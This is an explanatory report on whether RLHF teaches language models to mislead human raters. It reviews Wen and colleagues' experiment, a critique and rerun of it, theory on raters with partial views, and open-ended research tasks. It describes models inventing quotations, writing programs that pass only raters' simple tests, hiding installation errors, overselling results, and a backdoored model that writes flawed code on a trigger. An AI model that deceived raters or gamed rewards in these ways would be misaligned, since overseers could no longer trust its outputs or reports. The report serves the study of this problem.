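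Such slips are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026), mathematicians experienced in Lean translated the main results of 50 recent papers by hand and reviewed every statement in depth. Language models then searched the translations for mistakes and found real ones in 11 of the 50. The team fixed them before release and has found none since. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 fixes of this kind by 2 October 2026.

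For seven other papers, the audit found that the published theorem was false as written because the text left out an assumption. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of $\log \ell$, which is zero when $\ell = 1$, so it needs the condition $\ell \ge 2$. Specialists supply such conditions without thinking, but for a formal translation someone has to decide what the paper's mathematicians meant. Browning and colleagues sometimes wrote to them to ask.

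A formal translation can be wrong even when its statement is true and nontrivial. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, lists drafts that human or automated review corrected. One included a premise that the planned statement lacked and the proof never used, so the theorem covered fewer cases than it should have. Another proved an inequality although the same calculation had established an equality, and the weaker result doubled the error term at every later use. Lean's check could not catch either problem. An unexpectedly short proof is a better warning sign than a Lean error, and Browning and colleagues told their auditing models to look for one.

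By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. The most successful system, Axiom Prover, proved all 40, and the next proved 34. This ranking is only rough because the teams differed in computing budget, human help and access to the papers. The lack of accepted proofs for the other ten theorems is no evidence that they are false. Lean can certify a statement as true by checking a proof of it, but certifying it as false requires a proof of its negation.

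### Where formal checking stops

In August 2026, OpenAI published the ten results described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal model found the arguments and then formalised all ten main results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki read 18 assessments of the results and found no confirmed substantive error that remained unresolved in any principal result. They distinguish between the Lean proposition, the published theorem and the advertised achievement, and point out that a Lean certificate establishes only the proposition.

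One reviewer of the eighth chapter asked for major revision because the printed proof compressed its analysis too much to verify independently. The formal certificate does not help a reader check that text, which could contain a wrong step even though the theorem is true. An early audit of the sixth chapter reported an error that did not exist. The manuscript's formula concerned the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to concern the probability of success, and the reviewer refuted that altered version. The revised audit withdrew the objection.

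Lean also cannot check whether a proof credits the work it draws on. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more: 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. This time only about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that results without them could contain errors, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported. The independent advisory group it consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds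 of Breakthroughs*.

The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, after someone identified a sign error in a proof. It revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Because the public had been reading the manuscripts for only one day, the share withdrawn doesn't set an upper limit on how many are wrong.

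Most of the results have not been formalised, and the only evidence for them is the judgement of mathematicians who have read the proofs. Nobody knows how often these mathematicians approve a wrong proof. The formalised results cannot be used to measure this, because those theorems are all true if their translations are faithful. The withdrawn manuscripts are more useful, since a researcher could show them to reviewers who had not heard of the sign error and count how many approve them.

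## An experiment that trained models for approval and graded them by the key

Wen and colleagues measured how often raters approve wrong outputs on reading questions and short programs, before and after RLHF. They trained small models on signals that imitate raters' approval, had people judge the outputs, and used an answer key to count the mistakes. A later critique, based on re-running part of the work, disputes how much the result reflects normal training.

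### The models and their rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues reduced each QuALITY question to the right answer and the wrong answer that the unhurried readers had chosen most often. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. For the programming task, the model had to write a Python program that passed every test for an APPS problem.

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Llama-2-7B learned the format of the reading task from 531 examples from Michael and colleagues' debate study, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned from 2,148 APPS problems with human solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained each model to maximise a proxy reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

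The experiment used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 judgements that people in Khan and colleagues' study made of arguments written by humans or GPT-4. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one. Companies use Chatbot Arena ratings to train and advertise their products, so this signal is harder to dismiss as contrived.

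No large collection of human judgements existed for programs, so Wen and colleagues ran a pilot to see how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The proxy reward is based on this habit. A program earns 1 if it passes the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests are those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

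Wen and colleagues later compared this proxy with real verdicts. It predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between two raters. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with raters' verdicts. The verdicts therefore resembled a two-test check more than the answer key, so training could raise approval without raising correctness.

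### The raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and had each judge ten arguments as a trial. They kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience, dropping those who wrote careless tests or submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. The selection probably lowered the false positive rates, because it removed people who approved almost everything. Its effect on how much those rates changed during training is harder to guess, since someone who already approves everything can't be misled further.

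The raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each output, and no rater saw the same question twice. In the reading task, they had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument, and earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The study took 150 hours of human work.

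### What changed after training

Approval rose with all three training signals, but correctness barely changed.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
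| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

If the share of right outputs stays the same, the changes in approval and rater error show how many of the new approvals went to wrong outputs and how many to right ones. Each extra approval of a wrong output raises both approval and rater error, while each extra approval of a right output raises approval and lowers rater error. The rise in approved wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in approved right outputs is half the difference (approval minus error).

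For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so essentially all the new approvals were of wrong programs. With the general reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approvals of right answers by 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by 4.8. A 2-point change in correctness would shift any of these figures by only 1 point.

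The raters who judged the model trained on the task-specific signal were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It isn't clear why they approved fewer right answers. "Unsure" counted as not approving, so some of these errors may come from doubt.

The overall figures for approval and error come from the reweighted sample, and the false positive rates come from about 100 questions that both models got wrong. With so few questions, each rise in the false positive rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, treating the judgements as independent.

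Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few unusually gullible raters had produced the result. They compared each rater's error rates on the two models' outputs with a paired t-test, which gave p-values of 0.003 for each of the reading setups and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is borderline because only ten people judged programs, although nine of them got worse. These tests account for chance in which raters were hired but not in training, so a second model trained the same way might have been more or less misleading.

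Careless rating does not explain the result either. Raters on the reading task used the full three minutes for both models. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

In the reading task, raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the models were trained. In the programming task, most of the increase in approvals of wrong programs was at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

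### How the wrong outputs won approval

In the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was more convincing. One question concerned redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The right option was that this could improve publications overall, and the wrong one was that it would increase publishers' funds. The trained model argued for the wrong option with apparent quotations, one of which included an estimate that open access would add \$1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. The rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even a genuine estimate would concern the whole economy, not publishers' earnings.

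The starting model also contradicted itself. One rater complained that an argument explained in detail why option A was right and then gave reasons for option B. The trained model more often defended one option throughout. Both models made errors about cause and effect, but the trained model's were subtler. A rater with three minutes can notice a contradiction without reading the story, so she lost one of the few checks she had time for when the argument was consistent.

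In the programming task, raters usually wrote three to five tests for each program. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test, while wrong programs from the trained model often passed them all. This happened even when the trained model's program scored lower on the key, the APPS tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the rater accepted only the trained model's program.

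In another example, each person in a cinema queue pays for a 25-ruble ticket with a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note, and the program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked back at the previous two customers' notes without checking that there had been two customers, and the rater spotted this by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it included the check and passed all five of the rater's tests.

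The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so the model wrote more programs that pass such tests, and the raters' tests were simple too. The raters' tests were not the ones used in training, but the proxy was designed to imitate how these raters work, so some transfer from the proxy to people was likely from the start.

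Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations, using a small classifier called a probe. In earlier work by others, a probe had scored nearly perfectly (an AuROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their improved version of the method did little better than chance on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that a probe can only pick up a distinction that the model represents. The earlier model had to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without, whereas a model that has drifted towards code that passes easy tests need not represent any particular program as wrong.

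### Training on the key instead

If the flaws in the proxy reward caused the rise in false positives, rewarding correctness directly should prevent most of it. Wen and colleagues tested this on both tasks, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. People then judged the outputs on 160 questions chosen at random from the 250.

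Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This training did not reward good arguments, so the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". In the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

This training was the only kind that clearly made the models more correct, but it would look the least successful if judged by approval alone. It also serves as a control, showing that the features it shared with the main runs, such as the starting models and the reinforcement learning algorithm, cannot by themselves explain the large rise in false positives.

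### What the training code left out

The critique from the ICLR 2026 blog track mentioned earlier, which found that the reading models nearly always gave the same letter, is by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They had meant to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems and started by re-running the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the proxy reward rose during training and correctness fell slightly. The repeated letters then led them to inspect the code.

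They found that the code cut off each passage after 482 tokens. QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, so the model usually received about a tenth of the story. Some cutting was necessary because Llama-2-7B can take at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is 8.5 times the length of the text the model received.

To see how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and the cut passages and asked whether the cut one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These judgments come from a single language model, though it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage. The prompt also asked whether the cut passage settled the answer unambiguously, so some passages that GPT-4o judged insufficient may still have contained useful hints.

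The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, so they could not check quotations against the passage. The raters had the entire passage on screen for three minutes. That gave them more information than either the model or the reward model had, but they did not have time to use it all.

Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention these choices. An appendix table in the paper does leave the passage out of the task-specific reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers could not have worked out from the table what each model received.

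The problem was milder in the programming task. The code cut each prompt to 384 tokens, which removed part of the problem description in about 30% of cases (the critique's summary gives 35%). It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for raters to follow.

### When correctness can be learned

The critique argues that the reading model had little to learn except how to sound right. A short calculation makes this precise. Let $k$ be the right option, $y$ the option that the model picks, and $m$ everything that the model receives. Suppose $m$ leaves both options equally likely. The model's choice can depend only on $m$ and on chance, so

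$$P(y=k \mid m) = \tfrac12 P(y=A \mid m) + \tfrac12 P(y=B \mid m) = \tfrac12.$$

Training can change how often the model picks each option, but its accuracy on such questions stays at 50%.

If a share $u$ of all questions is unanswerable in this way, and the model gets half of those and all the others right, its accuracy is $1-u/2$. With $u$ at 86.4%, the ceiling is about 57%. The original model started at about 52%, so even a perfect training signal could have added only about 5 points. The options sometimes contain hints, though, and Khan and colleagues' human judges picked the right one 60% of the time without the story. If the model did equally well on the unanswerable questions, the ceiling would be about 65%. That would allow the gain in correctness that Wen and colleagues saw when they trained on the key, assuming that run used the same cut passages.

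Training pushes the model towards right answers only if the model can score higher by arguing for the right option than by arguing for the wrong one. If the reward model doesn't have the passage, an invented quotation scores the same as a genuine one that reads equally well. The model can then score about as high with either option, unless one sounds implausible on its own. If the reward model has the passage, it can score invented quotations lower, which gives the model an incentive to be right.

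Correctness can therefore improve reliably only if the model has information that separates right answers from wrong ones and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. If both are missing, the model can still earn a higher score, but only through features that score well whether or not the answer is true, most obviously persuasiveness, but also harmless habits such as a preferred length or layout.

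The cut passages affect the two main findings on reading differently. The model's accuracy could hardly move, so almost any rise in approval was bound to exceed the rise in correctness. But the setup did not guarantee a rise in the false positive rate. The features that the reward model favoured might have had no effect on people, and raters who had the passage could have gone on rejecting invented evidence as often as before. Instead, their approval rate for wrong answers rose by about 24 points, which is a real finding about the raters despite the cut passages.

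### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, this time giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, and adapted the reward model's prompt from Khan and colleagues' study. The table compares the reading runs.

| Run | Passage given to the model | What the reward was based on | Accuracy |
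|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, general reward model | About a tenth | Argument, without the passage | About 52% → about 50% |
| Wen and colleagues, trained on the key | Presumably about a tenth | Answer key | Rose |
| Chandna and colleagues, rerun | All | Argument and full passage | 49% → 72% |
| Chandna and colleagues, ablation | About a tenth | Argument, without the passage | Stayed near chance |
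| Not run by either team | All | Argument, without the passage | Unknown |

Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a setup to see what that part contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the passages from the reward model. The difference between 72% and near-chance accuracy shows that the passages produced most of the gain, which fits the calculation above.

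The ablation weakens another of their claims, that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the original training. The same information was missing in the ablation, yet by their definition there was no reward hacking. The older model or the older prompts must therefore have contributed, and Chandna and colleagues did not test which. The prompts may have mattered because the new ones describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, which would make invented quotations easier to penalise even without the passage. Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappears with a newer model or modest changes to the prompts.

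Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured, because it requires the proxy reward to go up while correctness goes down. It would exclude a model whose accuracy stayed near chance while its wrong answers became more persuasive, even though that model would mislead more raters than before.

Only a human study could have settled this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the original experiment. They argue, reasonably, that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. If the false positive rate had risen in the rerun as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, raters would have approved about 24 of the starting model's 51 wrong answers per 100 and about 20 of the trained model's 28. They would have been misled less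 often overall, even though the remaining wrong answers were much more convincing. The rerun's results are consistent with this outcome and also with no rise in the false positive rate.

Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward model or the training on programs. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had an academic budget. They see no reason why the task-specific setup would avoid the problem, since that reward model also learned without the story. This seems right for accuracy.

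They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that developers optimised on user feedback. They doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgements of hired raters, as they usually do in RLHF.

### The original team's reply

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the realism of the training on two grounds and address the question of intent.

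In their reply about the cut passages, they point out that truncation is common in popular training software, including the library they used. They agree that leading companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but think that many other developers do not. This is a fair explanation of how the cutting came about, but a less convincing defence of cutting nine tenths of a story when the task is to answer questions about it. A developer who compared the model's accuracy with guessing, or counted how often it answered "B", would have noticed that something was wrong.

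The experimenters say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. They compare this with the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which judges could not read the story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as an opponent who argued back or software that verified quotations. In addition, the raters in this experiment had the passage and could search it for three minutes, so a reward model without it imitates someone less able to check answers than they were.

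Another difficulty is that information can be withheld from the supervisor without being withheld from the model. Research on supervising capable systems concerns models that have more information than the people who judge them. Here the model received a tenth of the story and its raters had all of it. The last run in the table would best support the reply, since the model has the whole story and the reward model does not. That model could tell the truth and would have to learn whether doing so earns a higher reward.

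The reply describes the trained models as "model organisms", meaning models that researchers give a certain problem in order to study it. The flaws in the reward were part of the design, but Wen and colleagues did not intend the deception. They never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using an exploitable reward does not make every resulting behaviour intended, and that intent is a matter of degree.

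That last point is hard to deny, but the paper had contrasted its own "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier work that used flawed rewards designed to be exploited. The reply describes rewards with deliberate, synthetic flaws, which makes the experiment more like that earlier work. How often developers train under such conditions matters more than what these researchers intended, and neither side has data on it.

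### What survives on each task

The evidence about people is strongest on the reading task. Training with two different reward models, neither of which could check an argument against the story, produced wrong answers that raters accepted far more often, even with the story in front of them. Most raters got worse at judging answers, and the paired tests make it unlikely that this was due to chance in which raters were hired. Wen and colleagues had questioned whether tricks that earn high scores from a reward model would also work on people, and in this case they did.

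The reading task gives much weaker support to the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. The rerun suggests that a model with the full story would have become considerably more accurate, so correctness stayed flat in the original mostly because the passages were cut. The cuts may also explain the size of the rise in false positives, because a model that cannot find the right answer can improve its score only by arguing better. A model that can find it can also improve by answering correctly, and no one has measured how much of the improvement comes from each when people are the judges.

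The critique applies less to the programming result. The model received the complete problem description about 70% of the time. The reward came from running the program, so it depended partly on correctness. If problems with cut prompts made up 30% to 35% of those that both models got wrong, the false positive rate on them would have had to rise from about 30% to between 82% and 91% for cut prompts alone to cause the overall 18-point rise. Chandna and colleagues themselves would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults in the code explained most of the effect on this task.

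The run trained on the key is the best evidence that the shallow reward was the main cause. It presumably had the same cut prompts and program length limit, but it raised false positives much less. The two programming runs differed in their reward, which was two easy tests in one and the full set in the other.

It is uncertain how well the programming experiment represents RLHF, because its reward contained no human ratings. Wen and colleagues modelled the reward on the testing habits of their own raters, then showed the programs to those same raters. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a model for passing a shallow check produces programs that get past people who check in a similarly shallow way, but not that a reward model trained on people's actual ratings of programs would do the same. With ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, the size of the effect is uncertain too. The limit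 of 384 tokens may also have made the programs denser and harder to read. Repeating the training with a longer limit and new raters would show how much the limit contributed, but neither team has done so.

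## How open-ended work differs from tasks with a key

The models in Wen and colleagues' study chose between two answers or wrote short programs. Developers also use ratings to train models for research reports, advice and software design, which usually have no answer key. Several differences between the two kinds of work affect how far the study's results apply to open-ended tasks.

### Who could settle the question

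Researchers can write an answer key only for questions that someone can settle. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that careful readers disagreed on, and these studies can use a programming problem only if someone can write tests for it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests could show whether the Python program behaves like the Java one, but not whether a Python programmer would want to maintain it.

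Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

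Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people also judge with systematic errors.

The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* separates two sources of fuzziness. Either the goal is unclear, or it is clear but it is hard to check whether someone has reached it. More time and expertise can help with checking, but they can't produce a key when the goal is unclear, because two experts may want different things.

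Tasks with a key also contain open-ended parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches another model for bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found. A key for the finished code would not cover any of those decisions.

### One verdict or several

An answer key marks each output right or wrong. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike treats even the supervision of fuzzy tasks as a yes-or-no classification in which the truth is unavailable, though he grants that such tasks may have no single correct answer. A report can be accurate but incomplete, or thorough but badly argued, so a yes-or-no verdict depends on how high a standard the reviewer sets.

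The standard for judging a report wrong matters more as reports get longer. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. If a reviewer counts a report as wrong when it contains any false claim, about 33% of reports with 20 claims and about 64% of reports with 50 will be judged wrong. The same writer's error rate therefore varies greatly with length, and a false positive rate computed from these judgments also depends on the reviewer's standard.

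For open-ended tasks, developers often replace the single verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria for a grader to apply. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents on machine-made tasks, used both objective and open-ended tasks. On the objective tasks, automatic graders agreed with people on 108 of 110 judgements. On the open-ended side, five annotators examined 100 tasks and found two that were underspecified, four with faulty rubrics and two with faulty reports. One of the rubrics omitted an aspect of its task.

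Those counts are low, but the annotators could notice a missing criterion only if they thought of it themselves. They also examined reports that the project had kept for training, which are weak evidence about agents' reports in general.

People who grade without a strict rubric disagree more. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also gave different reasons for scores they all agreed on. A unanimous score can therefore hide disagreement about what made an answer good, and a model trained on such scores may learn to add references.

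### The same analysis as a function and as a report

Suppose a group of clinics sent text reminders to 500 patients and none to another 500, and then recorded who attended:

| | Attended | Did not attend | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| No reminder | 300 | 180 | 20 |

The first version of the task asks for a function that returns the difference in attendance between the groups, leaving out patients with no record. The right answer is 75% minus 62.5%, or 12.5 percentage points, and a test can check for it.

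The second version of the task is to write a one-page report on whether the reminders worked. The 12.5-point difference is accurate for the patients with records, but the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 20 points, depending on what the other 120 patients did. If none of them attended, attendance was 60% in both groups and the reminders made no difference. A careful analyst would give this range and ask why records went missing five times as often among patients who got reminders. A report could mislead by giving only the 12.5-point figure.

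| Fault | Would tests of the function reveal it? | Would a key with the correct figures reveal it in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the wrong total | Yes, if a test includes missing records | Yes |
| Crashing when a group is empty | Yes, if a test includes an empty group | Does not arise |
| Not mentioning the missing records | Does not arise, because the specification settles how to treat them | No |
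| Covering only the clinics where reminders seemed to work | Does not arise, because the test supplies the patients | Only if the key fixes which clinics count |
| Crediting the reminders although staff chose who received them | Does not arise, because the function makes no claim about causes | No |
| Claiming a second check that never took place | Does not arise | No, though a log of the work would |

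The specification rules out most of these faults in the function because whoever wrote it had already made the decisions that the model must make when writing the report. Apart from the invented check and the claim about causes, the report's faults can occur without a false sentence. On the reading task, by contrast, a model misleads by defending an option that the key marks as wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes similar faults, such as quietly relaxing a difficult constraint or skipping the hard part of a job. A grader could easily check a rubric item such as "states how many records are missing", but someone would first have to notice the gap in the data.

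### Raters who see only part of the work

The clinic manager sees the report but may not see the data or the analyses that the model tried and dropped. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened.

They assume that a rater forms a belief about the unseen part and prefers whichever output has the higher expected value under that belief. Let $J$ be the average true value of a model's work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that raters would assign to it from what they see. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the model with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it, counting zero whenever the error goes the other way. Then

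$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose one model is best by true value, another is best by the raters' estimates, and neither is best on both. Going from the first model to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left-hand side goes up, and either $E^+$ must rise or $E^-$ must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the work by more. They call the second overjustification, because the model gives up real value to show raters that it has done well.

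In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent tries to install software and the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the rater thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely, she values it at −3. The agent then scores better by hiding the failure than by showing it, although hiding it is worse for her. Hiding scores worse only when she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

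The clinic manager faces the same problem when a report doesn't mention missing records, because either there were none or the model left them out. If she usually assumes there were none, training on her ratings rewards the model for leaving them out. If raters instead assume that any check not described was never done, training rewards the model for filling pages with routine checks, even when the raters would have preferred a short report.

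Raters' approval matches true value when they see everything that matters. It also matches when the behaviour that looks best is the best, so an incomplete view does not always do harm. In theory, a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaves would also judge correctly on average, but no real rater has that knowledge.

On a task with a key, each output is worth 1 or 0. If raters are always sure of their verdicts, $E^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters had the whole story but too little time, which limits what they take in much as a partial view would. In open-ended work, raters may never be shown part of the work, such as a discarded analysis, and extra time with the report won't reveal it.

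Lang and colleagues tried training that takes the rater's partial view into account. In three of four small simulated cases, it led to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had not. The method requires knowing what raters believe about the part they cannot see, and sometimes even that is not enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, so no number of ratings can show how much a rater would mind that setting. The theory also assumes a single rater with consistent preferences, and the theorem does not give the size of the overestimate in practice.

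### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues claim that training on human feedback concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In an invented example of how this could happen, a model writes 100 reports, of which 10 contain a wrong figure and another 10 omit an important caveat. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong figures and 10% of the omissions, so on average they catch 9 errors and miss 11.

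Now suppose training reduces each kind of fault in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 2 wrong figures and 9 omissions. Reviewers would then catch 2.5 faults and miss 8.5. The number they catch has fallen by 72% and the number they miss by only 23%, so the reports have improved much less than one would conclude from the reviewers' records.

Even so, reviewers miss fewer faults than before. They would miss more only if training rewarded the omission itself, for instance because raters prefer a plain conclusion to a hedged one. If omissions then rose from 10 to 20, reviewers would miss more than 18 faults. Whether training makes matters worse or only hides how little they have improved therefore depends on whether omissions earn higher ratings.

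Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that people miss. Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` in a test of whether a model is scheming, which reveals the test to the model. Agents also produce research faster than people can review it carefully, so reviewers may hurry. These problems would remain even if developers stopped training on ratings.

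### Work that time will check

One reply is that much of this work is hard to check today but can be checked later. Six months after a strategy memo is written, some of its predictions have come true and others have not. Forecasts can be compared with what happened, and developers can see whether software works for its users. They could wait for these results and use them as an answer key. The clinics could send reminders to everyone next year and see whether attendance rises.

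Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has often corrected scientists' mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify.

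Griffin (2026) makes a similar concession in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* about business and about research that makes AI systems more capable. A document on company culture is hard to grade, but the company can look at its later profits. A research idea is hard to judge by itself, but researchers can eventually see whether it improves benchmark scores.

Griffin objects that some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for. A drug trial that goes straight to patients gives direct evidence, but if the drug fails, patients may already have died. Tests in a dish are safe but may not predict what happens in people. Research on making AI systems safe faces an extreme form of this trade-off, because nobody can deploy a dangerous superintelligent system, watch the catastrophe and then correct it. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and one obvious source,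 whether the work looks good to people, may itself be misleading.

Many open-ended tasks are much less dangerous, and for these the reply is a good one. But a result that arrives later is a noisier answer key than a test suite. Attendance could rise next year because of mild weather, and a bad year can follow a sound memo. People also rarely discover an omission from outcomes unless someone acts on the report, and some expert disputes go unresolved for years.

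### Which way the bias runs

Tasks with an answer key may understate how much training models on human approval leads them to mislead people, partly because these tasks give models an honest way to succeed. Passing simple tests is at least related to writing a correct program, and a model answering questions about a story it can read can raise its score by finding the right option. On open-ended work, raters may be unable to tell a careful analysis from a careless one that reads equally well, so the careful one gets no higher rating, even if the model could have produced it.

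Task selection adds to the bias. *benchmarking real work* argues that fuzzy tasks rarely appear in benchmarks because they are hard to grade, although they probably make up more of people's long projects. Models also tend to do better when they can measure their own progress, which they usually can on tasks that a program can grade. Greenblatt found overselling mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check, although he says he uses models in unusually demanding ways.

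Several features of the experiments tend to overstate how often people would be misled at work. Raters had three minutes for a long story, or could not read it at all. People using a model at work can take an afternoon, ask a colleague or open the data. A manager about to spend money on reminders also has more reason to check than a freelancer who earns \$3 for a correct verdict. Researchers chose hard questions and tempting wrong options, so wrong answers were common. Users of a reliable model would see fewer, though they might also be less alert to them.

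A three-minute time limit may be realistic for the people who produce training data, who often work quickly, but not for a specialist reading a report on her own project. A false positive rate measured under that limit therefore probably overstates how often the same kind of error would fool the specialist.

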